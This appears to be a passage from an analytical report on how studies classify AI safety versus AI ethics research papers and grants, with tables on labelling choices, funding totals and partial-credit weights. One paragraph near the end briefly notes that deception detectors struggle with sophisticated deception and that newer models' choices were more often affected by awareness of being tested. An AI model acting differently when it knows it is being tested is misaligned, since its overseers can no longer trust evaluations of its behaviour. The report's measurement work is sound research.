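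### Whether agreement between studies is independent evidence

The yearly safety shares from the Tracker and from Silva and Oduro are remarkably close, although the Tracker covers only three conferences.

| Year | Tracker, three conferences | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The two studies' nearly identical results are less reassuring than they would normally be, because the studies have a lot in common. Both sort papers into four classes with almost identical names. Both call the safety class "frontier & misalignment" and put truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI in another class. All 17 of the Tracker's safety subdomains also appear among Silva and Oduro's 19. Both studies used DeepSeek models, V4 Flash for the Tracker and V4.1 Flash for Silva and Oduro, and gave them only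 titles and abstracts.

Class names this similar probably have a common origin, though the overlap doesn't show who borrowed from whom. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their safety subdomains from published research agendas, which the Tracker's makers may have used too. Comparing the two sets of instructions would help settle this. The Tracker's are public, but Silva and Oduro plan to release theirs only once their paper is accepted.

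Shared methods can produce shared mistakes. If two labellers are each wrong about 10% of papers, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of papers and make the same mistake on only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, they will agree on every paper and still be wrong about 10%. The match between the two studies is therefore good evidence that the result can be repeated, but weaker evidence that the labels are right. The totals could also match even if the studies labelled individual papers differently, which a comparison of the two lists would reveal.

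Silva and Oduro's comparison with Roytburg and Miller is more independent, because the earlier study used different definitions, keywords and a model from another company. But the different definitions make the comparison hard to use as a check on labelling. If explainability papers count as safety, as they do for Roytburg and Miller, the two studies gave the same label to about 87% of the papers that both put in ethics or safety (kappa about 0.68). Across all 4,317 matched papers, including those that Silva and Oduro put in neither class, agreement falls to 53% and kappa to about 0.33. Most of that drop comes from Silva and Oduro's narrower definition of safety, so it is weak evidence of how accurately either study applied its own definitions.

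Agreement also varies widely between conferences. It is 96.6% at FAccT, an ethics conference, and 37.3% at NeurIPS. The FAccT figure is not very informative, because almost every paper there is about ethics and any reasonable method would agree on most of them. The classifications are least certain at the large machine-learning conferences, where safety's lead over ethics is largest.

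## How grants and public budgets are sorted

Funding is harder to classify than papers. A paper describes finished research, but the public record of a grant is often just a short abstract describing what the researchers plan to do. They may change their plans later, and they write the abstract partly to suit the funder.

One grant can also pay for several things. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave $737,000 to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group for interpretability research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. An analyst could count the whole grant as interpretability funding, or only a third of it.

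General support isn't tied to a subject, because recipients can spend it on any of their work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support, about 70% of what it gave to technical AI safety that year. OpenAI was building more capable systems as well as studying safety, so the label "technical safety" reflects what the donor hoped to support more than how the money was spent.

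Company research mostly doesn't appear in funding records. Companies publish papers, but they seldom publish what they spend on each subject. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It gave no dollar figure and disbanded the team in May 2024.

### A sample of 500 public grants

*Trust Issues*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, estimates how much of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding went to "trustworthy AI" in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a government agency that funds a great deal of American academic research. The report covers only the NSF's computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI work.

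The analysts searched NSF's online database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They made the search deliberately broad so that it would miss few AI grants, and it returned about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year and sorted them by hand from their titles and abstracts. Every grant got a primary label, and some also got a secondary or tertiary one. Four labels counted as trustworthy AI: robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. The others were "capabilities" for work that makes AI more competent, "application" for work that uses AI in another field, and "other" for grants that weren't about AI, which the analysts removed.

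By primary label, about 10% to 15% of AI funds went to trustworthy AI each year. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy rose from under 1% in 2018 to 5% or 6% in 2022 (the analysis gives both figures). The analysts couldn't explain the rise.

These shares are based on few grants. If all 100 grants in a year's sample had concerned AI and had been the same size, 6% would be six grants, and another random draw could easily have included three or eleven. The actual counts are probably smaller, since the samples included many grants unrelated to AI. The analysts did not expect a larger sample to change the proportions much. That is reasonable for the robustness share over all five years, but less so for the growth in the privacy share, since a few grants in 2022 could account for most of the change.

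About 18% of funds went to projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI. This figure includes the full value of grants where trustworthiness was only a secondary aim, such as developing a method that scores better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret. If about 12.5% of funds, the middle of the range, went to projects with a primary focus on trustworthy AI, then 5.5% went to projects with only a partial focus. Counting that 5.5% at 40% of its value, as many governments do for climate aid, would bring the total to about 15%.

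The analysts could have labeled some grants differently. Their example of an interpretability grant is a project that works out which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm score it highly. Someone who studies hiring discrimination might call that a bias audit. The analysts also didn't count a grant as fairness research just because its abstract promised to involve researchers from underrepresented groups, since that doesn't make a model less biased. A keyword search could easily have counted such grants as present-harm work.

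The word "catastrophic" is just as unreliable. The Federation describes robustness research as a way to prevent "catastrophic failure" in unfamiliar situations, meaning that a system breaks down badly. A search for the word would therefore find grants about image classifiers.

The analysts recommend that NSF ask all AI applicants to explain how their projects contribute to trustworthy AI. This might improve the research, but it would also make abstracts mention trustworthiness more often, so a later count by the same method would rise even if nobody changed what they studied.

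The analysis is dated because it stops in 2022, before NSF started its own programme on AI safety. It also covers only one directorate, so it probably understates present-harm work by leaving out any research on AI's social effects that NSF's social scientists funded.

### The same shares in different categories

The Federation wasn't comparing present-harm work with catastrophic-risk work, so its four labels don't match those categories. Anyone using its figures for that comparison has to decide which category each label belongs in.

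| How a coder assigns the labels | Catastrophic-risk share of AI funds | Present-harm share of AI funds |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and interpretability against fairness, without privacy | 8% | 2% |
| The same, with privacy as present harm, 2018 | 8% | 2% to 3% |
| The same, with privacy as present harm, 2022 | 8% | 7% to 8% |
| Robustness and interpretability split evenly, privacy as present harm, 2022 | 4% | 11% to 12% |
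| Only labels defined by a catastrophic aim, 2022 | 0% | 7% to 8% |

The figures for robustness, interpretability and fairness are five-year averages, because the analysts found no trend in any of them. Depending on the row, catastrophic-risk work exceeds present-harm work by four to one, roughly equals it, or is recorded as zero. The zero arises because none of the categories is defined by a catastrophic aim, though a few abstracts might mention one.

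The four-to-one ratio is hard to defend because it requires counting all the robustness money as catastrophic-risk work, although much of this research was about keeping narrow systems accurate when their data change. If robustness and interpretability are treated as the dual-purpose work in the break-even formula given earlier, catastrophic risk would have needed 63% to 69% of the credit for this work to match present-harm funding in 2018, and 94% to 100% in 2022. The growth in privacy grants accounts for the whole difference, so a coder who kept the same rule for five years could report a sharp shift in the balance even though spending on robustness and interpretability stayed flat.

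The Federation published its sample with the labels, so readers can also re-sort the grants one by one, which would be a better test than moving whole categories.

### One million dollars for interpretability

In a history of AI safety funding published online in 2026, only $1.04 million of the $763.6 million in itemised grants is tagged "interpretability". The 79 grants are part of a table of 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, each tagged with a year, an organisation, a research direction, an amount and a source.

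The compiler compared the money with scientific attention, which means the number of preprints whose titles or abstracts match certain phrases. Matches for interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. For each direction, the compiler then calculated

ratio = papers on the subject / (money for the subject × papers per dollar across the field)

A ratio of 1 means that a subject gets as many papers as expected from its funding. Interpretability had a ratio of 36.9, the highest of any direction. The paper count uses keywords, so it depends on the wording of the search. An earlier search included the bare word "interpretability", but the compiler dropped it because it matched many general machine learning papers.

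The money is easier to check because Open Philanthropy publishes a page for each grant. It gave $2.64 million to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, for interpretability work led by Nora Belrose. That is two and a half times the compiler's figure for all funders and all years. It also gave Northeastern University $1.10 million for David Bau's research on interpreting language models (Open Philanthropy, 2024), which alone exceeds the compiler's figure. *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records a smaller grant to the same university. Five more grants bring the total to $5.94 million.

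| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Open Philanthropy | $2,642,273 | Interpretability |
| Northeastern University | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 | Interpreting language models |
| Harvard University | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Interpretability, controllability and safety |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Open Philanthropy | $737,000 | Interpretability, course materials and mentoring |
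| Leap Labs | Open Philanthropy | $230,000 | Interpretability |
| Northeastern University | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Neel Nanda | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | Interpretability |
| FAR AI | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | Interpretability |

Two of the eight grants also had other purposes. Without them, the total is $4.20 million, which is still four times the compiler's figure. Open Philanthropy may have made more such grants.

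If the field's average stays the same, interpretability's ratio is 38.4 divided by its funding in millions of dollars, so interpretability would look evenly funded at about $38 million.

| Money counted as interpretability | Total | Ratio of attention to money |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler's figure | $1.04 million | 37 |
| The eight Open Philanthropy grants | $5.94 million | 6.5 |
| Plus an NSF grant for studying models' internals | $14.94 million | 2.6 |
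| Plus venture capital for Goodfire, an interpretability company | $64.94 million | 0.6 |

The NSF grant gave Northeastern $9 million for a shared research platform. The Goodfire money is a $50 million investment, which the compiler had good reason to leave out because investors, unlike donors, expect a return. But including it would move interpretability from the most neglected subject in the table to a comfortably funded one. The compiler probably missed grants for other subjects too, so none of these ratios is a proper estimate.

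#### General support, academic grants and company research

General support probably explains part of the low published total for interpretability. More than half of the itemised money is not assigned to a research subject, because $326.1 million went to "field-building", such as fellowships and government programmes, and another $83.6 million is listed without a direction. If 1% of the field-building money paid for interpretability, that would be $3.3 million, three times the published total.

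Grants can also be classified by what the recipient did later. The compiler associates Redwood Research, a nonprofit, with AI control, for which it had a formal agenda by 2023. But Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund had given Redwood $26.7 million in 2021 and 2022. If a tenth of that had paid for interpretability, it would be more than twice the compiler's total.

Ordinary academic funding is a larger gap. The Federation estimated that interpretability received about 2% of the computing directorate's AI money, and that NSF as a whole spent nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If the directorate provided only half of that, interpretability would have received about $8 million a year. The compiler's itemised list includes just one NSF programme, which isn't mainly about interpretability. The funding total therefore omits ordinary NSF grants even when the preprints they funded are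 included in the paper count. This probably happens often, since the AI Safety Research Tracker could link only a small minority of safety papers to a safety organisation or funder.

Companies have the same effect. AI companies publish a good deal of interpretability research, as Delaney and colleagues found, but their spending on researchers' salaries and computers is not grant money. The only corporate money in the itemised list is $9.2 million from an industry fund, or 1.2% of the total. Without the companies' budgets, it is impossible to calculate how much of the gap their research explains. The missing grants alone show that the $1 million figure is wrong, so it shouldn't be used as evidence that donors neglect interpretability.

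### Whether government overtook philanthropy

According to the same history, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes. Philanthropy still leads in the itemised grants across all years, by $415 million to $339 million, so the claim refers to annual funding.

Whether government or philanthropy provided more in 2023 depends on when an analyst counts a government budget. The British government announced £100 million, about $125 million, for the body that became the AI Security Institute. If an analyst records all of it in 2023 and adds $10 million from NSF, government leads the two biggest philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by $135 million to about $88 million. But the compiler also puts the institute's annual budget at about £50 million. Counting only that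 amount reduces the government total to about $73 million, which puts philanthropy ahead. The same question arises for Canada's figure, which covers five years, and Australia's, which covers four.

The later years are more doubtful. Open Philanthropy hadn't published a figure for its 2025 AI spending, so the compiler had none. The funder's public grants that year under its funds for AI and global catastrophic risks came to about $400 million, more than the government money in the compiler's list for all years combined. Some of the $400 million may have gone to risks other than AI. Even so, government's lead in 2025 seems to result from the missing figure.

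Analysts tend to classify philanthropic and government money differently, which matters when comparing the present-harm and catastrophic-risk agendas. They label philanthropic grants by funder, because the funder often states its cause. A government rarely has one cause, so they label each public programme or institute as a whole.

### Labelling by funder

An analyst coding by funder assigns each grant to the cause its funder supports. This is easy for Open Philanthropy, which names a focus area for each grant. Its eight interpretability grants all fall under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", including one to Harvard researchers studying whether language models form an internal picture of the user. The hiring experiments described earlier suggest that such a picture could also lead a model to treat people unfairly.

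The method fails when funders with different aims share a programme. NSF ran its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. The programme's planned budget was $20 million over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, includes concerns from both agendas. It mentions healthcare and criminal justice as settings where unsafe systems can do harm. It also lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures researchers should prevent, which is close to the worry about loss of control. Researchers could propose to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic but not to defend systems against attackers, so the programme is narrower than the Federation's robustness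 category, which includes adversarial inputs.

The first awards totaled $10.9 million across 11 projects, with a limit of $1.5 million per project. Most of the projects that NSF describes concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids or general methods for keeping autonomous systems safe. One, at Harvard, addresses the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term". Another, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aims to prevent bias and discrimination, among other things.

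| Ground for the label | Catastrophic-risk total | Present-harm total |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the philanthropic partner | $10.9 million | $0 |
| Cause of the partner, for its quarter of the money only | $2.7 million | $0 |
| General mission of NSF | $0 | $0 |
| Long-term safety or discrimination named in the project's description | At most $1.5 million | At most $1.5 million |
| Harm that the systems could do now, such as crashes | $0 | Up to $10.9 million |

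The $2.7 million figure depends on the partner's $5 million being part of the planned $20 million and on NSF spreading it evenly. The fourth row may count too much as catastrophic-risk work, because "long term" doesn't necessarily mean catastrophic. Most of the programme is probably best labelled dual-purpose or reliability work, since some of the methods might also work on much more capable systems.

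Grants, unlike papers, can be counted twice when one funder gives money to another to distribute. An analyst who adds Open Philanthropy's grants to NSF's programmes will count the $5 million once as a grant to NSF and again when NSF passes it on to universities. The 2026 history notes this overlap.

Coding by funder can also separate similar projects from the same laboratory. Bau leads both the $9 million NSF platform and the work Open Philanthropy funded at Northeastern, and both concern what happens inside language models. A coder who goes by funder would count the Open Philanthropy work as catastrophic-risk research and leave the NSF platform unclassified, or count it as present-harm research based on NSF's remarks on social impact.

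NSF has also joined with philanthropic partners to fund responsible technology, a phrase that sounds like present-harm work. The awards NSF lists include a project on teaching AI ethics, one on AI and biosecurity, and one on quantum technology that isn't about AI. Any single label for the whole round would be wrong for some of the awards.

### Labelling a whole institution

When an institute doesn't publish its spending by subject, analysts often give its whole budget one label, and the choice of label can change the totals a lot. The 2026 history reports $96.7 million for evaluations, of which $76 million is the budgets of four public bodies: the AI safety institutes of Canada, Australia and the United States, and the EU's AI Office. But it files the British institute's money, about $159 million, under field-building.

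All of these bodies test or oversee AI systems, so the difference in labels is hard to justify. Moving the four budgets to field-building would shrink evaluations by 79%, to $20.7 million. Moving the British money to evaluations instead would increase evaluations to about $256 million. The EU's AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so governance would be at least as good a label for it.

Britain's AI Security Institute studies emotional dependence on chatbots as well as biological weapons. A coder who classified the institute by its name would count its whole budget as catastrophic-risk spending. If the institute had an annual budget of £50 million and spent a tenth of it on emotional dependence and similar subjects, that coder would misclassify £5 million a year.

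The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded platform at Northeastern, is harder to classify because its purpose depends on who uses it. It gives American researchers access to the internal computations of very large language models, which few universities can afford to run. One team might use it to trace gender bias and another to look for signs of deception. NSF justifies the platform both as a way to learn what makes models safe and secure and as a contribution to ethics, transparency and social responsibility. The grant also pays for training students and for work with public interest groups.

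An analyst could divide the $9 million in proportion to the computing time each kind of project used, but only after the researchers had done the work. This method would also leave out the training and treat a tool that anyone can reuse as if it belonged to its first users. Until records of computing time exist, it makes more sense to put the whole grant in a shared category than to guess a share from the announcement.

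In *Trace*, a database of AI safety funding from the funding platform Manifund, AI systems assign most of the cause-area tags, which Manifund warns may be inaccurate. For funders that don't report their donations, Manifund uses its own best guesses.

Mislabeling a grant can distort totals much more than mislabeling a paper, because each paper counts once and grants differ enormously in size. Mislabeling the Canadian institute's $36.5 million would have six times the effect of mislabeling all eight interpretability grants listed above combined. Analysts who can check only some of their labels by hand should therefore start with the largest grants.

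## Giving partial credit to adjacent research

A paper that isn't about catastrophic risk may still help prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps less than a paper written for that purpose. An analyst can allow for this by counting research in neighbouring areas at a reduced weight. If an hour of neighbouring research helps a fifth as much as an hour of dedicated research, the weight is 0.2, or a discount of 80%.

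Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, used this method to test the claim that catastrophic-risk work is neglected. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2020. 80,000 Hours had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe. Leech thought such figures were too low because they left out academics who worked on related problems for other reasons. His numbers describe the field before ChatGPT and are now out of date, but the method still works with newer ones.

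### Leech's model

Leech counted research as AI safety if it would help people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. This category is narrower than catastrophic-risk work because it leaves out most research on misuse.

He began with dedicated researchers, using several overlapping lists. An annual review of the field covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, 94 people had posted since late 2018, and he knew that 37 of them were working full-time. A public database listed 778 names, but many were inactive or worked on other risks. He thought perhaps a third of dedicated work took place at universities, and he counted that work only as dedicated to avoid counting it twice.

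He then estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Most of them did nothing relevant to controlling AGI, so he needed the share who did. He built it from four smaller shares:

- C, the share of AI work that makes systems more capable
- S, the share of AI work on the safety of existing systems
- K, the share of capabilities work that also makes existing systems safer
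- T, the share of work on existing systems' safety that also helps with AGI

The relevant share R is then

R = (C × K × T) + (S × T)

The areas he had in mind include robustness, transparency and parts of algorithmic fairness, which he took from Critch and Krueger's list of research directions. Robustness shows why he included capabilities work, since a system that breaks on noisy data is both unsafe and not very useful. Transparency had the clearest link to AGI, because six of eleven proposals at the time for aligning AGI relied on it.

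Finally, he assumed that adjacent work was 80% less effective than dedicated work, which he considered a very high discount.

Leech thought none of the four shares was obvious, so he put his guesses in an online calculator and invited readers to replace them. With invented values of 80% for C, 5% for S, and 10% each for K and T, R is 1.3%. For 93,500 academics, the middle of his range, that gives about 1,216 people. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 243 dedicated researchers, about twice the 110 in the annual review.

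He concluded that academics contributed at least the same order of magnitude as dedicated researchers. He was confident that the contribution was notable but not in any particular figure, and warned readers not to trust the model's averages. He had tried to keep the estimate low by leaving out companies, other academic disciplines, and professors' influence on students and policy. But he didn't think the result should change anyone's priorities much, because the field was still tiny compared with spending on more capable AI.

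T matters more than the other shares because it multiplies both halves of the formula. If research on existing systems doesn't help with AGI at all, R is zero no matter how many academics there are. Leech acknowledged this.

### The discount at which the conclusion flips

Let E be the number of dedicated researchers and N the number of academics who work on AI. The two contributions are equal when the discount is

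d = 1 − E / (N × R)

With a higher discount, dedicated researchers contribute more. The table uses 93,500 for N and two of Leech's counts for E. The count of 778 is an extreme case because it includes so many people who were not working on AI safety.

| Relevant share of academic AI work (R) | Academics counted before the discount | Break-even discount, 110 dedicated | Break-even discount, 778 dedicated |
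|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 468 | 76% | None: dedicated researchers always lead |
| 1% | 935 | 88% | 17% |
| 2% | 1,870 | 94% | 58% |
| 5% | 4,675 | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 9,350 | 99% | 92% |

At Leech's discount of 80%, academics contribute more than the 110 dedicated researchers if R is above about 0.6%, and more than the 778 if it is above about 4.2%. About 2% of AI research is safety research under ETO's broad definition, which is above the first threshold but below the second. But that definition includes many kinds of safety work. If only a quarter of it helped with AGI, R would be 0.5% before adding any capabilities work, and even the 110 dedicated researchers would contribute more than academics.

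But "the same order" is a weaker claim than "more". If it means at least a tenth as much, the claim holds for any discount up to almost 99%, given an R of 1% and 110 dedicated researchers.

The headcount of 110 went out of date quickly. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, listed 277 technical researchers at dedicated organisations or working independently, under a definition that excluded AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. Replacing 110 with 277 lowers the break-even discount in the invented 1.3% example from 91% to 77%, so an 80% discount would put dedicated researchers ahead. This is only a rough update, because the number of academics had probably grown as well.

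Newer data from the AI Safety Research Tracker allow the same calculation with papers instead of people and without a guess about R. If the 150 papers from 2026 with a verified link to a safety organisation or funder represent dedicated work, and the other 804 represent adjacent work, the break-even discount is 1 − 150/804, or 81%, close to the 80% Leech assumed. But 150 is a lower bound, and if the true number of linked papers were 225, the break-even discount would be 69%. The discount for the 804 papers should also probably be smaller than 80%, because a language model had already classified them as safety research, so they are closer to the subject than most of the work Leech had in mind.

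Leech also predicted that academics might eventually do far more safety research than the dedicated organisations. The Tracker's figures for published papers give this some support. However, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research as moving from universities to AI companies, which don't publish everything they do.

### Whether alignment needs focused attention

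The main reply to Leech was that the discount should be much heavier. One commenter thought alignment probably requires focused attention, and people with other goals rarely help with the core problems. The commenter estimated that dedicated researchers do about 70% of all the work, weighted by value, and gave Leech's view of the relative contributions roughly a 30% chance of being right.

But 70% is consistent with Leech's main claim. If adjacent work supplies the other 30%, it contributes three-sevenths as much as dedicated work, which most people would call the same order of magnitude. The disagreement is about how much each adjacent researcher contributes. In the Tracker's data, a 70% share for the 150 linked papers implies that each of the other 804 is worth about 8% of a linked paper.

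The commenter also saw a problem with Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including methods for inferring a person's goals from behaviour, and named two 2019 results by dedicated researchers that he thought were more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across. He agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than counting researchers, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's results that way. He also said he had assumed that general AI research skills transfer fairly well to alignment, which the commenter might dispute. He later summed up his post by saying "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

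That is a fair description, but without the numbers the argument shows only that adjacent work deserves some credit. The claim about orders of magnitude depends on R and the discount.

Another commenter guessed that research becomes anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful when the researcher doesn't know about the risk. In the invented example, a 10% discount leaves the equivalent of 1,094 dedicated researchers, ten times the dedicated headcount, while a 98% discount leaves 24, less than a quarter of that headcount.

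Researchers who know about existential risk can also write as if they didn't. Hendrycks and three co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom he thought would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He later presented many of the same research areas in a post about reducing that risk. An analyst who gave the paper less credit because it didn't seem focused on existential risk would be penalizing it for its style.

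Two other objections apply to any weighted total. First, adding up contributions assumes that progress in one area can make up for a lack of progress in another. A commenter pointed out that this holds for rival methods of doing the same job, but alignment and robustness may both be necessary. If so, a thousand more robustness papers won't help much while nobody works on alignment. Second, weights between 0 and 1 can't represent harm. Another commenter argued that mainstream AI research mostly speeds up capabilities or is neutral, while dedicated research mostly favours safety. Someone who accepts this might give some adjacent work a negative weight.

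### Evidence on transfer

T is a question about transfer, and researchers can collect some evidence on it before AGI exists. They could apply a method developed on one model, unchanged, to a stronger successor and measure how much of the effect remains. Suppose an edit to a model's activations cuts a gap in interview rates from 12 points to 2. If the same procedure cuts the gap in the successor from 12 points to 7, half of the benefit has transferred.

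The 2025 and 2026 results described earlier don't measure this, though several are relevant to it. Karvonen and Marks's edit against hiring bias also worked on real résumés, which is transfer to new data within the same model. Detectors have trouble with sophisticated deception, so they may do worse on models that are better at deceiving. Awareness of being tested affected the choices of Anthropic's newer models more often than those of its older ones. If that trend continues, a testing method that was informative about one generation of models may be less informative about the next. None of these results justifies a particular value for T, but together they give more reason to doubt that safety tests and deception detectors will transfer than to doubt that bias corrections will.

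Some techniques may fail to transfer because they lack one component. Formal verification can prove that a network meets a specification, but a commenter on Leech's post objected that nobody can yet write one for "doesn't manipulate us". If so, better verification tools would be of little use now but perhaps very useful later, and a single discount can't reflect both.

### Direct and indirect effort

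Todd, of 80,000 Hours, agreed with Leech's central point but replied that most problems receive help from people working on something else. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort, as opposed to the direct effort of people trying to solve the problem. For example, much biomedical research may help against ageing, though few of the researchers are trying to prevent it. Todd concluded that Leech's argument should lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety receives more indirect effort than other problems do. Another commenter similarly said that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals.

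If indirect effort raises every problem's total by the same proportion, the ranking of problems stays the same. Applying the same discount to every problem doesn't guarantee this, because some problems have far more neighbouring research than others.

| | Dedicated researchers | Adjacent researchers | Total at an 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Problem B | 200 | 200 | 240 |

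Problem A looks more neglected if an analyst counts only dedicated researchers, but B looks more neglected after adjacent research gets partial credit. Todd expected this adjustment to matter most for problems that look very small, so AI safety would probably seem less neglected next to climate change but perhaps not next to other small fields. Leech accepted the point about rankings but thought the absolute level still mattered, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of academics are likely to join them.

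80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, and allows for indirect effort when it judges how easily more people could make progress. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, shows how hard it is to separate the two. He adapted Leech's academic share to exclude indirect work, which gave a mean of 580 technical staff, with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848. Two other methods, based on staff counts at known organisations, gave means of 196 and 267. The geometric mean of all three, which Hilton used to combine them, is about 312 technical staff, compared with about 229 without the method based on Leech's. The guess about academics therefore raised the estimate by more than a third, even under a definition meant to exclude adjacent work.

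### Critch's scores as weights

An analyst can also use a different weight for each research area. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) provides possible weights. It gives each of ten areas a score out of 10 for how much contributions to that area would help existential safety. Interpretability and accountability each got 8, fairness 6, and robustness to changing conditions 1. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective".

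Critch based the scores largely on what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid something. Companies find a demand harder to dismiss if researchers have already shown that it is technically feasible. He thought work on fairness and interpretability was already answering such demands and so strengthening the case for governing AI at all. He also hoped interpretability would let institutions that rely on AI understand one another well enough to cooperate. He scored robustness low because he expected companies to use it mainly to release products sooner.

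The table shows how these weights affect the Federation of American Scientists' figures for public grants. It compares Critch's scores divided by 10 with a yes-or-no label that counts robustness and interpretability as catastrophic-risk work.

| Area | Share of AI funds | Yes-or-no label | Critch's weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6% | 6% | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Interpretability | 2% | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
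| Fairness | 2% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| Total | 10% | 8% | | 3.4% |

Robustness falls from three-quarters of the total to less than a fifth. Fairness, which the label excluded, contributes twice as much as robustness. The Federation had no category for accountability, so one of Critch's two highest scores has no effect here.

The scores were not designed for assigning partial credit. They rate the value of further contributions, not the average value of existing grants, and an 8 doesn't mean 80% as useful as dedicated research. Some of the most dedicated areas score badly. Critch gave agent foundations a 3 and preference learning, which teaches AI what people want, a 1. He thought better alignment methods would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time for treaties. Silva and Oduro give agent foundations full credit as safety work and fairness none, whereas Critch rates fairness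 twice as high as agent foundations.

Other experts disagreed with the scores. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the score of 1 for robustness. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better methods change when it is released but not how reliable it is. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, in which case better methods would also make the released systems more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much to these decisions that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. If robustness scored 5 instead of 1, it would contribute 3% in the table, more than half of a total of 5.8%.

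Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected to the favourable view of accountability, arguing that many demands for it are unjust or ineffective, such as rules that established companies shape to keep out competitors. An average score for an area can also hide large differences within it. A commenter on Leech's post who worked on deploying AI in hospital radiology believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI models had very little value for understanding how they work. If that were true of the Federation's interpretability grants and the remaining tenth kept Critch's weight, their weighted share would fall from 1.6% to 0.16%.

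### Credit in the other direction

Leech and Critch both asked how much other research helps against catastrophe. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much catastrophic-risk work helps against present harms. A comparison needs both estimates, because giving credit in only one direction favours one side.

Silva and Oduro's six-year totals show the effect. If each ethics paper also counts as a fraction x of a safety paper, and each safety paper as a fraction y of an ethics paper, the totals are

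catastrophic-risk = 2,182 + 4,226x

present-harm = 4,226 + 2,182y

If safety papers get no credit toward present harms, safety catches up when ethics papers get 48% credit toward catastrophic risk. If both kinds of paper get equal credit, safety never catches up. At 20% each, for example, ethics' lead shrinks from 2,044 papers to 1,635. In 2025, safety led by 69 papers. Giving 20% credit only to ethics papers would increase that lead to about 312, and giving it to both would reduce it to 55.

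If we generously apply Critch's 0.6 for fairness to all ethics papers as the value of x, safety would lead unless y were above about 22%. The only available figures on y are the shares of safety abstracts that mention harm to people, which average about 11% across the eight subdomains listed earlier. At that value, safety would lead by about 250 papers. But y could be higher, because abstracts don't show how other people will later use a method.

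A better estimate of y would start from reductions in present harm. An analyst could sample successful corrections to biased or unsafe products, follow their citations back, and record how many depended on research meant to prevent a catastrophe.
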